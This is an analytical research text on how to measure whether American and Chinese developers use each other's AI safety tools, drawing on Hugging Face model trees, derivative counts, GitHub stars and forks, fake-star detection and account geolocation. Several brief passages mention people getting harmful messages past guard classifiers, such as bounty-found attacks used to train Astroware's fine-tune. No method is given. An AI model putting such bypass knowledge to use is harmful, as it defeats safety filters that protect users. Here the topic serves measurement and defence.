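Reports that Meta refused Llama access to applicants because they were in China are hard to verify. Applicants give their country on Meta's form, so Meta could reject them on that basis, but it doesn't publish how many applications it rejects from each country. The instructions on OpenI mention that Meta has to approve each request, but not that it excludes anyone by country.

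HF-Mirror's instructions are weak evidence against a complete ban. They use Meta's Llama 2 as the example of a gated model, so the operator presumably expected at least some users in China to get approval. But those users may have listed another country on the form.

It is even less clear that refusals led people to use copies on ModelScope. Neither ggg_0963 nor the CSDN tutorial mentions a refusal, and convenience is a simpler explanation. To get Llama Guard through the Hub, a developer in China has to reach a blocked site, fill in a form, wait for approval and create a token, while downloading it from ModelScope takes one command. Many people would choose the copy even if Meta approved every application.

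Comparing gated and open American models on ModelScope wouldn't settle the question either. If the gated ones were unusually popular there, the cause could be refusals or just the trouble of applying. Meta's application records would be more useful. If Meta had rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants from China, refusals could explain a good deal of the demand for copies, much more than if it had approved 900. The records would still leave out people who didn't apply because they expected to be refused.

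## What does a model tree show about who builds on a safety model?

A developer in China who downloads Llama Guard through a mirror may leave no record on Hugging Face. If the developer retrains the model and publishes the result there, the new model gets its own page, with an account name and often a link to Llama Guard. Hugging Face builds its model trees from these links.

### How a model gets into a tree

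Hugging Face relies on uploaders to report where their models came from. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, they name the parent in a field called `base_model`, in the metadata at the top of the model card. An adapter for Llama Guard could have this entry:

```yaml
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-Guard-3-8B
base_model_relation: adapter
license: llama3.1
```

The Hub has four categories of derivative. A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only with its parent. A merge combines the weights of several models, so its entry lists more than one parent. The fourth kind is a quantization, such as TensorBlock's copy of Llama Guard. If the uploader doesn't state the relation, the Hub infers it.

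Training software often fills in the parent model's name. It did so for *laaj_9k_3epochs*, a Llama Guard adapter on Hugging Face, whose card still contains the software's note asking the user to proofread it. The name is probably accurate, because the software had to load the parent to train the adapter. But the card doesn't explain why anyone made the adapter, since its section on intended uses contains only "More information needed".

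An uploader can also declare any model as the parent, and Hugging Face's documentation doesn't mention a check. The spam models of June 2024, which were listed with a Qwen model as their parent, show how easily junk gets into a tree.

### How complete are the records?

Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for searching model trees, covered about 887,000 models, of which 336,632 (37.95%) had a declared parent and 550,293 had none. These figures are undated but probably from 2024, because *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), covers 1.86 million models, more than twice as many.

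The 37.95% is a share of all models, including those trained from scratch, which have no parent to declare. The share of derivatives that declare a parent is therefore higher. If one in five models were trained from scratch, it would be about 47%, but nobody knows how many actually were.

Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a model card. The other third had no `base_model` field to fill in, because that field is part of the card, but some of them may record their parent elsewhere. For example, *Upload LlamaForCausalLM*, another adapter on Hugging Face, was uploaded without a card, but its configuration file lists Llama Guard 3 8B as the parent.

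Even well-known laboratories leave the field for a model's parent empty. The dataset of Hugging Face model records published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (Horwitz et al., 2025) includes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made from a Qwen model, as the name suggests. The model had about 1.5 million monthly downloads in March 2025 but no declared parent.

Llama Guard 3 8B had the same problem. The list of changes from Protect AI shows that somebody later added the `base_model` field to Meta's repository. Until then, the repository had no such field linking Llama Guard to its parent, Llama 3.1.

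The records have improved partly because Hugging Face's staff ask for them. In *Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI* (2024), julien-c, an employee, suggested the base_model field to bartowski, who publishes quantized models. Bartowski promised to include it from then on. In *Add metadata and improve model card* (2026), another employee, nielsr, offered to add it to someone else's model. A model's tree can therefore grow just because people have started to document the models derived from it.

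The gaps may also differ by country. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that American patents rarely mention Chinese models, although researchers at American companies often discuss them in papers. They suspect that legal review and political caution discourage disclosure. If American companies are similarly reluctant to name a Chinese parent on the Hub, which nobody seems to have tested, model trees will undercount what they build on Chinese models.

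### Finding parents from the weights

The weights can show that two models are related even if the uploader left the field empty. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model of the same design. A simple measure of the distance between models A and B is

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights in the same position in each model. Suppose Llama Guard had only three weights, 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80. A model with weights 0.51, −0.22 and 0.79 would be about 0.02 away and probably a relative. One with weights −0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 would be about 1.33 away. Real models have billions of weights, but the calculation is the same.

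Adapters leave a more specific pattern. The most common kind, LoRA, describes a large change to the weights with two small tables of numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA adapter of rank 16 uses 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. If somebody merges the adapter into the parent and publishes the result as a new model, two small tables can still describe the difference between the models, which is hard to explain unless one came from the other.

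The distance between two models is the same in either direction, so it doesn't show which is the parent. Upload dates help, and Laufer and colleagues cite a finding by Sclocchi and colleagues that models with larger weights overall tend to be higher up in the family tree. Horwitz and colleagues also propose placing undocumented models using common patterns in how people train and publish them.

For a guard model, this search would take fairly little work, because a researcher would only need to check models with the same size and design. Each candidate would have to be compared with both Llama Guard and Llama 3.1, since the two are closely related. Even a perfect family tree wouldn't show where the developers live.

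### How counting rules change the totals

IBM's language model Granite 3.1 shows how much the total depends on what counts as a derivative. In Laufer and colleagues' data, its tree has 146 derivatives over several generations. Only 18 of those are direct children, and 13 of the 18 are quantizations. A report could correctly count 146 models built from Granite 3.1, 18 if it included only direct children, or 5 if it also left out quantizations.

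Qwen has the same problem on a much larger scale. Hugging Face counted over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen models in March 2026, or more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged Qwen. Hugging Face doesn't explain which tags it used. If they include tags for a model's internal design, the larger total adds some real derivatives that lack a declared parent, such as DeepSeek's, which is tagged `qwen2`. But it could also add models whose developers copied only the design. Reka Flash 3, for example, is tagged `llama`, although Reka trained it from scratch.

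The publisher's own models can raise the total too. Qwen released QwQ-32B on 5 March 2025. Within a week, the model had at least six children, two of which were Qwen's own quantizations.

*The ATOM Report* uses stricter criteria, counting a derivative only if it has more than five lifetime downloads and its declared parent is one of the language models the report tracks. It also leaves out copies in GGUF and MLX, another format for running models on personal computers. By this method, Chinese models' share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The European share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%, which leaves about 26% for American models.

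These shares, like the report's shares of downloads, are based on the country of the parent model's publisher. If a startup in Texas fine-tunes Qwen, the new model counts toward China's 70%. The figure therefore shows how popular Chinese models are as a starting point, but not who builds on them. Qwen alone had 69%, so all other Chinese publishers together had about one percentage point.

The spam also affects the report's timeline. *The ATOM Report* states that Qwen became the leading parent "as early as June 2024", but elsewhere it attributes that month's unusual figure mostly to spam. Meta's share peaked at 44% two months later, so Qwen's lasting lead probably began after that.

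The study of South Korean developers mentioned earlier avoids the confusion about countries because it started with accounts known to be South Korean and then checked which models they had used. A similar study of Chinese and American accounts would be much more useful here than the 70% figure. It would have to count guard models separately, since *The ATOM Report* mostly leaves out small classifiers and probably their derivatives too.

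### The trees of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Both guard models have few known derivatives. For comparison, the fiftieth most popular parent in Librarian Bots' ranking had 512 children.

| Type | Llama Guard 3 8B | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizations | 15 (April 2025) | 9, of the 8B model (February 2026) |
| Adapters | At least 4 | At least 3, of the 0.6B model |
| Fine-tunes | Unknown | At least 1, of the 4B model |
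| Merges | Unknown | Unknown |

The count of 15 comes from the model tree on TensorBlock's page, and the count of 9 comes from the tree on *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, ShahzebKhoso's page for another quantized copy. The second tree also lists Qwen3-8B, the general-purpose model the guard is built on. The nine quantizations are most likely copies of the guard, because Qwen3-8B is so popular that it almost certainly has far more than nine.

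Most quantizations are weak evidence that anyone uses these models for safety. Some people convert almost every popular new model so that others can run it at home. The account aashish1904, which uploads for a group called QuantFactory, converted both guard models, according to QuantFactory's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B-GGUF* and the file list for its Llama Guard copy. Another uploader uses a model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B GGUF Models* on Hugging Face, to advertise AI assistants and a network-monitoring program. Meta also offers an 8-bit version of Llama Guard, so one of the 15 may be Meta's own.

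The adapters are more interesting, but counting them overstates the number of developers. Three of the four for Llama Guard come from one account, which also made *laaj_5k_3epochs_all_Scode* and *laaj_15k_label_only*. The names suggest the developer was trying different amounts and kinds of training data. All three adapters for Qwen3Guard come from Vikram Jha of MuVeraAI, who describes them together in *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* (2026).

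The fine-tune is Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha* (2026), which screens users' messages before they reach a chatbot. Astroware trained it partly on attacks found by people who earn rewards for getting harmful messages past the filter. It scored slightly better on average than the original Qwen3Guard across seven benchmarks, though the score on one of them, HarmBench, didn't change.

None of these derivatives can confidently be counted as Chinese or American. Jha gives an employer and an ORCID, a public researcher identifier that could lead to more information about where Jha works. Astroware is an organisation, so one could look up its headquarters, as Longpre and colleagues did for other publishers. The account behind the three Llama Guard adapters would be harder to place. This group therefore has no confirmed Chinese derivatives of Llama Guard and no confirmed American derivatives of Qwen3Guard,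 though the true numbers could be higher.

The languages a derivative supports might help a little in identifying who built it. Meta doesn't list Chinese among Llama Guard's supported languages, so a derivative that adds it would probably be for Chinese-speaking users. It would also stand out, because Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to support fewer languages than the original and become English-only. But the developer could just as well be in Taiwan or Singapore as in mainland China.

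### Changing a foreign guard model or building a new one

People can modify a foreign safety model or train their own safety model from a foreign general-purpose one, and the two are easy to confuse. Only the first uses another country's safety tool, as a laboratory in Beijing would if it retrained Llama Guard on Chinese text. A laboratory in Boston that trained a new guard from Qwen3-8B would be using a Chinese language model, but would supply the safety training and the definitions of harm itself.

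Some safety models are clearly built on a general-purpose model from another country. The best example is one of HarmBench's judge classifiers, which is fine-tuned from the French company Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, though this example doesn't involve China. The research model *ProbGuard* could be one that does, since it is one of 1,983 declared fine-tunes of the Chinese model Qwen3-8B, but its developer's country isn't clear.

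Outside safety, it is easy to find examples of American and Chinese developers building on each other's models. Horwitz and colleagues' data include olmOCR, which the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI built from a Qwen model to read text in documents, and r1-1776, which the American company Perplexity built from DeepSeek-R1. Jin and colleagues also found that developers in both countries widely adopted each other's general-purpose models. Some of these developers have probably built guard models from them too.

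A confirmed case of developers modifying the other country's safety model is harder to find. Baidu's PaddleNLP developers adapted Meta's sample code for Llama Guard, and Mozilla.ai wrote code that runs Qwen3Guard. Both developers' countries are known, but they worked on the software around the model, not the model itself, and neither project appears in a model tree.

One of the Llama Guard adapters, *laaj_15k_label_only*, provides some evidence of use across borders, even though its developer's country is unknown. The developer trained it on a dataset named `beavertails_15k_`. BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers labelled for harm, which researchers at Peking University published. Unless the dataset's name is misleading, the developer used an American guard model and Chinese safety data, so at least one of them came from abroad wherever the developer is.

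### Why a derivative is better evidence than a download

A fine-tune or adapter almost always means that somebody picked the guard model, ran it and tried to change it, whereas a program can download the model thousands of times without anybody choosing it. Each fine-tune or adapter counts only once, however often software loads it. Because the weights are public, other people can check what changed.

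For example, Jha trained an adapter for Qwen3Guard on 11,272 texts labelled either safe or unsafe, without the original model's third label, "controversial", and then compared the adapted model with the original on 2,275 test items.

| | Original | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| Items labelled controversial | 122 | 0 |

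The adapter caught more harmful text but stopped using the "controversial" label. Jha trained two more adapters that changed different parts of the model, and both also stopped using the label. The likely cause was therefore the training data, which taught the model to give only two answers. Jha warns that if a company has set its system to let controversial text through, the setting will silently stop working.

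Jha must have used Qwen3Guard closely to find this, and the published results show far more about that use than the model's 1.3 million monthly downloads do. But the adapter had only 11 downloads in a month, and Astroware's fine-tune had 13. QuantFactory's copy of the same small Qwen3Guard had 584, although it is only the original converted to another format. Ranking these derivatives by downloads would put the two most informative ones last, and Longpre and colleagues' minimum of 200 downloads might exclude both.

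A derivative doesn't prove that anyone relies on the model. Jha published the adapter as a failed experiment and allows only research use. Astroware describes its model as an early release that isn't ready for production in every category of harm.

### What the trees miss

Most users of a guard model probably never modify it, so they don't appear in its tree. They can still adjust how it filters text without changing the weights. Mozilla.ai's library, according to its *qwen3 guard* documentation, converts Qwen3Guard's three labels into risk scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. It blocks text labelled controversial by default, but one setting lets that text through. A company could adapt the filter to its own rules this way, and the Hub would record no derivative.

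Companies also have a good reason to keep a modified guard model private, because anyone with a copy can practise getting harmful messages past it. Companies that fine-tune general-purpose models don't usually have this reason, so model trees may miss an even larger share of the derivatives of guard models than of other models.

Some public derivatives are also missing from model trees. Astroware names the parent model in the text of its model card, but the page shows no tree, so the company probably left the `base_model` field empty. Astroware also calls the parent "Qwen/Qwen3Guard-4B", while Qwen's name for it is Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, so a search for the exact name could miss the derivative too.

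Searching by name doesn't work reliably for Llama Guard either. Meta's licence, as PaddleNLP reproduces it, requires anyone who publishes a model made with Llama to start its name with "Llama", but the three adapters whose names start with "laaj" don't follow this rule. Exact copies are another gap because they fit none of the Hub's four categories. For example, the user Tonycoder11 has a model called *Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B*, which looks like a copy of Alibaba's.

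Developers can also build on a model by using its answers as training data. DeepSeek made its Qwen-based model by training a Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Similarly, Meta had Llama 2 and Llama 3 write example answers for Llama Guard's training data. The Hub has no category for this kind of relation. If a Chinese company used Llama Guard to label a million messages and then trained its own guard model on the labels, it would have relied heavily on an American safety tool, but the new model's weights could come entirely from Qwen. Neither the tree nor a comparison of weights would reveal the connection.

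Finally, each platform keeps its own records. OpenCSG, a Chinese model-hosting platform, also groups derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantizations, according to OpenCSG's *Model Tree*. If a Chinese developer published a modified Llama Guard only there or on ModelScope, it would not appear in Llama Guard's tree on Hugging Face. Because China blocks Hugging Face, the trees there probably omit more Chinese derivatives of Llama Guard than American derivatives of Qwen3Guard.

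## What do GitHub stars and forks show about users?

Hugging Face doesn't show who downloaded a model, but GitHub lists the accounts that starred or forked a repository. An analyst can look up each account and sometimes find a country.

Starring a repository takes one click. Forking copies it to another GitHub account, while cloning copies it to the user's own computer. A researcher in Beijing needs only a clone to run HarmBench, so she could use the benchmark for years without starring or forking it.

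The public can't see how often people clone a repository. According to GitHub's *Viewing traffic to a repository*, anyone with permission to change the code can see the number of full clones, the visitors from the past 14 days, the sites they came from and the most popular pages. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository traffic* lists the fields, and none gives a country. The closest clue to location is the list of the ten sites that most visitors came from. If the Chinese programming site CSDN appeared there, HarmBench's owners could infer some interest from China, but not how many of those visitors cloned the code.

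Developers use Inspect, a framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, to write and run tests of language models. On 29 August 2025, ecosyste.ms recorded 1,281 stars and 286 forks for it. By around June 2026, it had 2,170 stars (up 69%) and 550 forks (up 92%). The faster growth in forks could mean more outside contributors, but coding agents also usually need a fork to propose a change to somebody else's project.

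### Why people star a repository

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed the last person to star each of 4,370 popular repositories to ask why. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% were bookmarking the project, and 36.7% had used it or were using it. People could give more than one reason. One had starred a project "because I wanted to try using it later".

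Most survey respondents who starred a project didn't mention using it. It would be a mistake to estimate that Inspect has 796 users by multiplying its 2,170 stars by the 36.7% who did, because the survey covered the most popular repositories of 2017, nearly a third of them written in JavaScript, and didn't include people who use a tool without starring it.

### Fake stars

In the same survey, 73% of developers said they considered a project's stars before using or contributing to it, which gives publishers a reason to buy stars. Merchants usually sell them in batches of 50 or 100.

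*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public event records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. For the second pattern, the paper's program, StarScout, looks for at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, where each repository received stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days.

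The latest version of the study, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, reports 6.0 million suspected fake stars across 26,254 repositories. Some of these repositories probably never bought stars, because fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. The researchers therefore kept only repositories where fake stars exceeded 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, there were more than 50 fake stars and they made up over half of that month's stars. This left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected fake stars.

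StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories that passed the stricter test had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that StarScout finds something suspicious, but most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. GitHub would have had reason to delete those anyway, so the deletions are weaker evidence that StarScout is right when it flags an ordinary AI project.

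AI projects were the largest group after spam and malware among the surviving repositories that He and colleagues examined. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of software for building AI agents, flags 27.7% of the AI project Langflow's 146,655 stars. Nearly all the flagged stars came from accounts created on the day they starred the project. Some may be fake, but a fashionable AI project could also attract real people who joined GitHub to follow it.

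Small purchases of stars are hard to detect. Fifty purchased stars would be about 2% of Inspect's total, far below StarScout's 10% threshold. Forks may also be fake. About 7.5% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns mostly starred and forked repositories, and He and colleagues believe that some merchants sell both stars and forks.

Bought stars don't seem to bring real users. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those packages. Three months later, they found no discernible effect on downloads, forks or other activity. The experiment was too small to rule out a subtle effect, such as one company adopting a package because of its stars.

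### Most forks are never changed

Many people fork a repository to propose a change to the original, which on GitHub usually means editing the fork and then opening a pull request. Some want to develop their own version. A great many forks remain inactive.

*Framework Code Samples*, a 2019 study, checked how many forks of example programs for two software frameworks had at least one commit (a saved set of changes) of their own. Only 3% of 25,106 forks of Android examples did, and 15% of 7,025 forks of SpringBoot examples. At those rates, between 17 and 83 of Inspect's 550 forks would contain any changes. The shares may well be higher for a tool like Inspect, because people often copy example programs just to read them.

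Independently developed forks are much rarer. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 5,801,648 forks of 2,000 popular repositories. They kept a fork only if it had new commits in the past 12 months, at least ten stars, and at least 100 commits that didn't come from the original project. Of these forks, 3,820 passed, or about 0.07%. (The paper gives 0.08%. It also gives 2,900,824 as the number of forks left after non-software projects were removed, but this looks like a misplaced decimal point, because the average number of forks per repository is 2,900.824.) At that rate, Inspect would have less than one independently developed fork.

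These rules are too strict for finding users of a safety tool, because a laboratory could adapt HarmBench in 20 commits without its fork ever receiving a star. *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks* (2022) uses a looser test, which requires more than three stars and more than three commits that are not in the original repository. For safety tools, it would make sense to drop the star requirement and read the commits.

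| Commits in the fork | Most likely purpose |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original's | A saved copy, or preparation for a change that never came |
| A few, which also appear in a pull request to the original | Contributing to the project |
| Many over several months, which the original lacks | Developing a separate version |

A fork's owner may have worked only on a branch (a parallel line of changes) other than the main one, so it is worth checking every branch before calling the fork untouched. Looking at pull requests isn't enough either, because most changes stay in the fork. Zhu and colleagues found that only 6.92% of the commits in the active forks they studied ever appeared in a pull request.

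A fork made to propose a change is good evidence of use, since somebody who fixes a bug in Inspect has probably run it, but a fork with no changes is about as informative as a star.

AlignmentResearch forked HarmBench to get the R2D2 training method to run. Forks like this are worth looking for because a researcher can look up where the owner is headquartered, though the account name doesn't include a country. This fork isn't evidence of use in China, but one by a Chinese company that added Chinese-language requests to HarmBench would be, especially if the commits came from several employees. A Chinese fork of Inspect would show use of a British tool rather than an American one.

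### How to place an account in a country

GitHub profiles have an optional location field, and people can type anything into it. *Art in Humanity's Code* (2026), which checked the main contributors to a random sample of repositories, gives "Tatooine", "my basement" and "the Internet" as examples. *Catch-Up and Come Home* (2026), a study of migration, tried to locate tens of millions of accounts. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs, Schueller and colleagues, 2021) tried to locate people with at least 100 commits in two years. *pymatgen* (2026) covers the contributors to a single materials-science library.

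| Accounts | Number | With a declared location |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts in *Catch-Up and Come Home* | 44.3 million | about 23% |
| Main contributors in *Art in Humanity's Code* | 96,581 | 23% |
| Active contributors in Wachs and colleagues | 1,124,874 | 45% |
| Contributors to *pymatgen* | 276 | 55% |
| Survey respondents in Borges and Valente | 791 | 79% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some count only locations that researchers could match to a real place and others count any text. But very active people and people who answer surveys seem more likely to give a location. People who only star a repository are probably closer to the top of the table than the bottom.

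Accounts that list no location distort the country shares if people in one country are less likely to list one. Suppose a safety tool has 1,000 stars, 200 of them from people in China. If 12.5% of the people in China and 28% of the others list a location, 25 accounts will show a location in China and 224 will show one elsewhere. China's share will appear to be about 10% instead of 20%.

Nobody seems to know how large this bias is for Chinese users. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, report that declared locations closely match those derived from internet addresses. *The Software Complexity of Nations* (2024) nevertheless describes internet addresses as considerably more reliable, because users can enter a fictional place as their declared location. For China, the two counts could agree and both be too low, since a developer who uses a VPN may also leave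 the location blank.

Researchers fill some of the gaps with other clues:

- **Employers.** The team behind *pymatgen* looked up the affiliations of contributors with no declared location and placed 57 of the 124. In total they placed 76% of the contributors, who had made 95% of the accepted changes. An employer's headquarters can mislead, though, since a Tencent engineer may work in California.
- **Email addresses.** Commits contain an email address, and an ending such as .cn or a university's domain suggests a country. Email addresses and linked Twitter accounts together raised the number of people that Wachs and colleagues could place from 502,415 to 587,852. They warn that the use of both varies a lot by country. Addresses at qq.com, a popular Chinese service, end in .com, so a search for .cn would miss them.
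- **Commit times.** A commit also records the time zone set on the author's computer. China's is UTC+8, which it shares with Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia, among others. Rossi (2022), in *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, combined time zones with email endings and authors' names, and still placed people only in 12 world regions.

The last two clues need commits, so they are no use for stars or untouched forks.

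The hour of the day alone is a much worse guide to a developer's country. In their study of how American export controls affected open AI projects, Jin and colleagues assigned every fork made in hour 17 or earlier to China and every later one to the United States, which gives China 18 of the 24 hours. If the hours are in UTC, as is usual for GitHub's event records, a developer in New York who forks a project at ten in the morning counts as Chinese, as does nearly everyone who forks one in Berlin during office hours. The method might detect a sudden change in activity, but it can't show which country's developers forked HarmBench.

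### What OSS Insight and GitHub publish by country

OSS Insight is a free website that analyses GitHub's public records and, unlike GitHub, gives a country breakdown for a single repository. According to OSSInsight's *Public API*, no account is needed to request the countries of people who starred a repository, opened issues or created pull requests. The listed requests don't cover people who forked the repository, so an analyst would have to look up the fork owners one by one.

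OSS Insight's own example is TiDB, a database from PingCAP, which also runs the site. It lists 9,183 stars from China (59.36%) and 1,542 from the United States (9.97%). A query in *Explore Deep in 4.6 Billion GitHub Events* (Feng, 2022) shows that these percentages include only stars from accounts with a known country, which implies about 15,470 such stars. If TiDB had 30,000 stars altogether, the data would show only that at least 30.6% came from China.

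Breaking stars down by country also excludes many throwaway accounts, since those rarely list a location. More than half of Langflow's stars came from accounts with empty profiles, so the breakdown would omit all of those stars. A seller of fake stars could still invent locations for its accounts.

OSS Insight also ranks the employers that people name on their profiles. In 2022, Tencent and Alibaba were the two most common employers among people who had starred Moby, the code behind the American company Docker's software. This is decent evidence that engineers at Chinese companies were paying attention to an American project, though a star doesn't show that they used it.

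The same requests would work for HarmBench and Inspect. The number of people in China who opened issues or pull requests would be more useful than the number who starred either project, because people usually run a tool before they report a problem with it. A country's share of stars also needs a baseline. In 2021, Wachs and colleagues found that 24.6% of the active GitHub contributors they could locate were in the United States and 5.8% were in China. If 6% of the HarmBench stargazers who could be located were in China, that would be roughly the share expected for any GitHub project.

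GitHub publishes country data in the Innovation Graph, which locates people by their internet addresses. GitHub's *Methodology* describes eight measures, published every quarter since 2020 for each economy with at least 100 developers doing the relevant activity. The measures are code uploads, developers, organisations, repositories, programming languages, licences, topics and collaboration between economies. They cover only public activity and don't include stars, forks or figures for individual repositories.

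Topics, the labels that owners attach to their projects, come closest to showing interest in AI safety. But Inspect had no topics in August 2025, so work on it wouldn't have shown up in topic data. The Innovation Graph could show that American and Chinese developers are collaborating more, but not that any of them are working on a safety tool.

### Access from China and copies on Chinese sites

GitHub is one of the few large Western platforms that people in China can reach without a VPN. In *China May Stay Permanently Behind the US in Generative AI*, a former GitHub employee wrote in November 2023 that the site was accessible "albeit with lots of performance issues". The employee attributed this access to the Chinese technology industry's dependence on code hosted there, and said the industry came to a halt when the government previously tried to block the site. Stars and forks therefore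 probably miss fewer Chinese developers than Hugging Face's figures do.

Slow connections to GitHub are still a good reason to use a copy on Gitee or GitCode, two Chinese code-hosting sites with their own stars and forks. If one person copied HarmBench to Gitee and a hundred engineers cloned it from there, its stars and forks on GitHub wouldn't change. GitHub might record one extra clone, but only the repository's owners could see it.

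Commit histories can reveal copies made without the fork button. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) treats two repositories as related if they share part of their commit history. This works across websites because each commit's identifier is calculated from its contents and the history before it, so a full copy of HarmBench on Gitee would have the same identifiers as the original. *An Exploratory Study to Find Motives Behind Cross-platform Forks* (2020) also presents an algorithm for finding copies on other platforms.

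The method fails if somebody downloads only the files and uploads them as a new project, because the new project lacks the original commit history. An analyst could still search Gitee for distinctive pieces of HarmBench's code, or for the wording of its harmful behaviours.

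## Can several signals together establish use in another country?

Several signals together can establish that somebody in another country uses a safety tool, provided that at least one of them would be very unlikely if nobody there used it. They are much worse at showing how many people use it.

A signal supports the claim that American developers use Qwen3Guard only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

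$$LR = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here $H$ is the claim, $E$ is the evidence, and $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. The new odds of the claim are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of $P(E \mid H)$ to the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false. If that ratio is one, even evidence that looks impressive leaves the odds unchanged.

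Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that American developers use Qwen3Guard, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each row below shows how one piece of evidence would change that 20%. The probabilities are invented.

| Evidence | Probability if they use it | Probability if they don't | Likelihood ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a million monthly downloads | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 24% |
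| An American laboratory publishes a fine-tune | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 98% |
| Nobody finds such a fine-tune | 80% | 99.9% | 0.8 | 17% |

The download total is very weak evidence of American use because test pipelines, or users in China and India, could produce a million downloads without any Americans. The fine-tune is strong evidence because it could hardly exist unless somebody at the laboratory had used the model. The main risk is misidentifying who made it or where they are. Code that loads Qwen3Guard in an American company's product would be similarly strong evidence. Shen and Sood argue that signals in general are informative only if they are hard to produce without the quality they are supposed to indicate.

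The lack of any confirmed Chinese derivative of Llama Guard is weak evidence against Chinese use. Most users never publish a derivative, so finding none is likely even if people in China use it (see the last row).

The ratio also depends on the exact claim. One American fine-tune is excellent evidence that somebody in the United States uses Qwen3Guard, but poor evidence that a thousand companies do, because one fine-tune would be unsurprising whether the model had ten users there or ten thousand. A derivative whose maker's country is unknown, like Astroware's, shows that someone used the model but not where.

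Other signals fall in between. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B* explains how to run the guard model on a server. Whoever wrote it probably expected people to want it, but software projects write guides for many models. AMAImedia's *Qwen3 8B Guard Gen NOESIS AWQ INT4* (2026) is a quantized copy of Qwen3Guard, and the company says its own dubbing software doesn't use it directly. The copy is strong evidence that somebody ran Qwen3Guard, but almost no evidence that AMAImedia relies on it to filter anything.

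### What the totals allow

Suppose the Hub counts $N$ downloads of a model in a month and publishes no country data. If $n_X$ of them came from country X, all that follows is

$$0 \le n_X \le N$$

The published totals are consistent with anywhere from zero to 1,334,225 American downloads of Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B in the month to 11 June 2026, and anywhere from zero to about 114,000 Chinese downloads of Llama Guard 3 8B in January 2025, although the extremes are implausible.

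$N$ is an upper limit on downloads from the Hub but not on use, because the count misses internal copies and hosted versions such as Cloudflare's. A model with 38 downloads a month could in principle be screening messages for millions of people.

Other evidence can narrow these ranges. A named user raises the minimum number of users from zero to one. The Qwen Team published test results for Llama Guard, so that model has had at least one user in China. Mozilla.ai wrote and tested code to run Qwen3Guard, so that model has almost certainly had at least one in the United States. Finding more named users would not lower the maximum.

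ModelScope's count and Meta's request logs could be more useful. This table shows how they might narrow the range for monthly downloads of Llama Guard in China, from the Hub and ModelScope combined. Only the 114,000 is a real figure.

| Information available | Fewest downloads | Most downloads |
|---|---|---|
| The Hub's total of 114,000 | 0 | No limit, since ModelScope's count is unknown |
| Also a ModelScope count of 20,000, at least half of it from China | 10,000 | 134,000 |
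| Also Hub logs that place 2,000 requests in China and show that 90,000 came from elsewhere | 12,000 | 44,000 |

In the last row, between 2,000 and 24,000 of the Hub's downloads came from China. The 22,000 uncertain downloads could be from people using VPNs. Meta might be able to locate the 90,000 because they came from its own test machines, or from other test systems that it recognised by their software. If it knew only the internet addresses, it couldn't exclude so many.

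These ranges are for downloads, not users. The ModelScope row depends on an assumption about what share of ModelScope's users are in China. Without that assumption, the minimum falls to zero.

### Do downloads track use in code?

Researchers have tried to find out how often developers build software with models on the Hub, mostly by searching public code on GitHub. The results suggest that heavily downloaded models appear in more code, but that the relationship is too loose to estimate one model's use from its downloads.

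Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2024) built *PeaTMOSS*, a dataset that links models to the projects that load them. They listed 474 code patterns that 27 Python libraries use to load models, then searched for these patterns in GitHub repositories with at least five stars. For the most popular libraries, they also analysed the structure of the code to exclude false matches, such as lines that a programmer had disabled. This left 28,575 repositories, and they could identify the model being loaded in 15,129 of them.

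Those repositories loaded only 2,530 different models, although the dataset covers 281,638. Jiang and colleagues studied 14,296 models in detail, nearly all of which had more than 50 monthly downloads, and the repositories loaded at most 18% of these. So most models with a modest number of downloads had no visible user in this sample. *PeaTMOSS* doesn't test whether models with more downloads also had more users.

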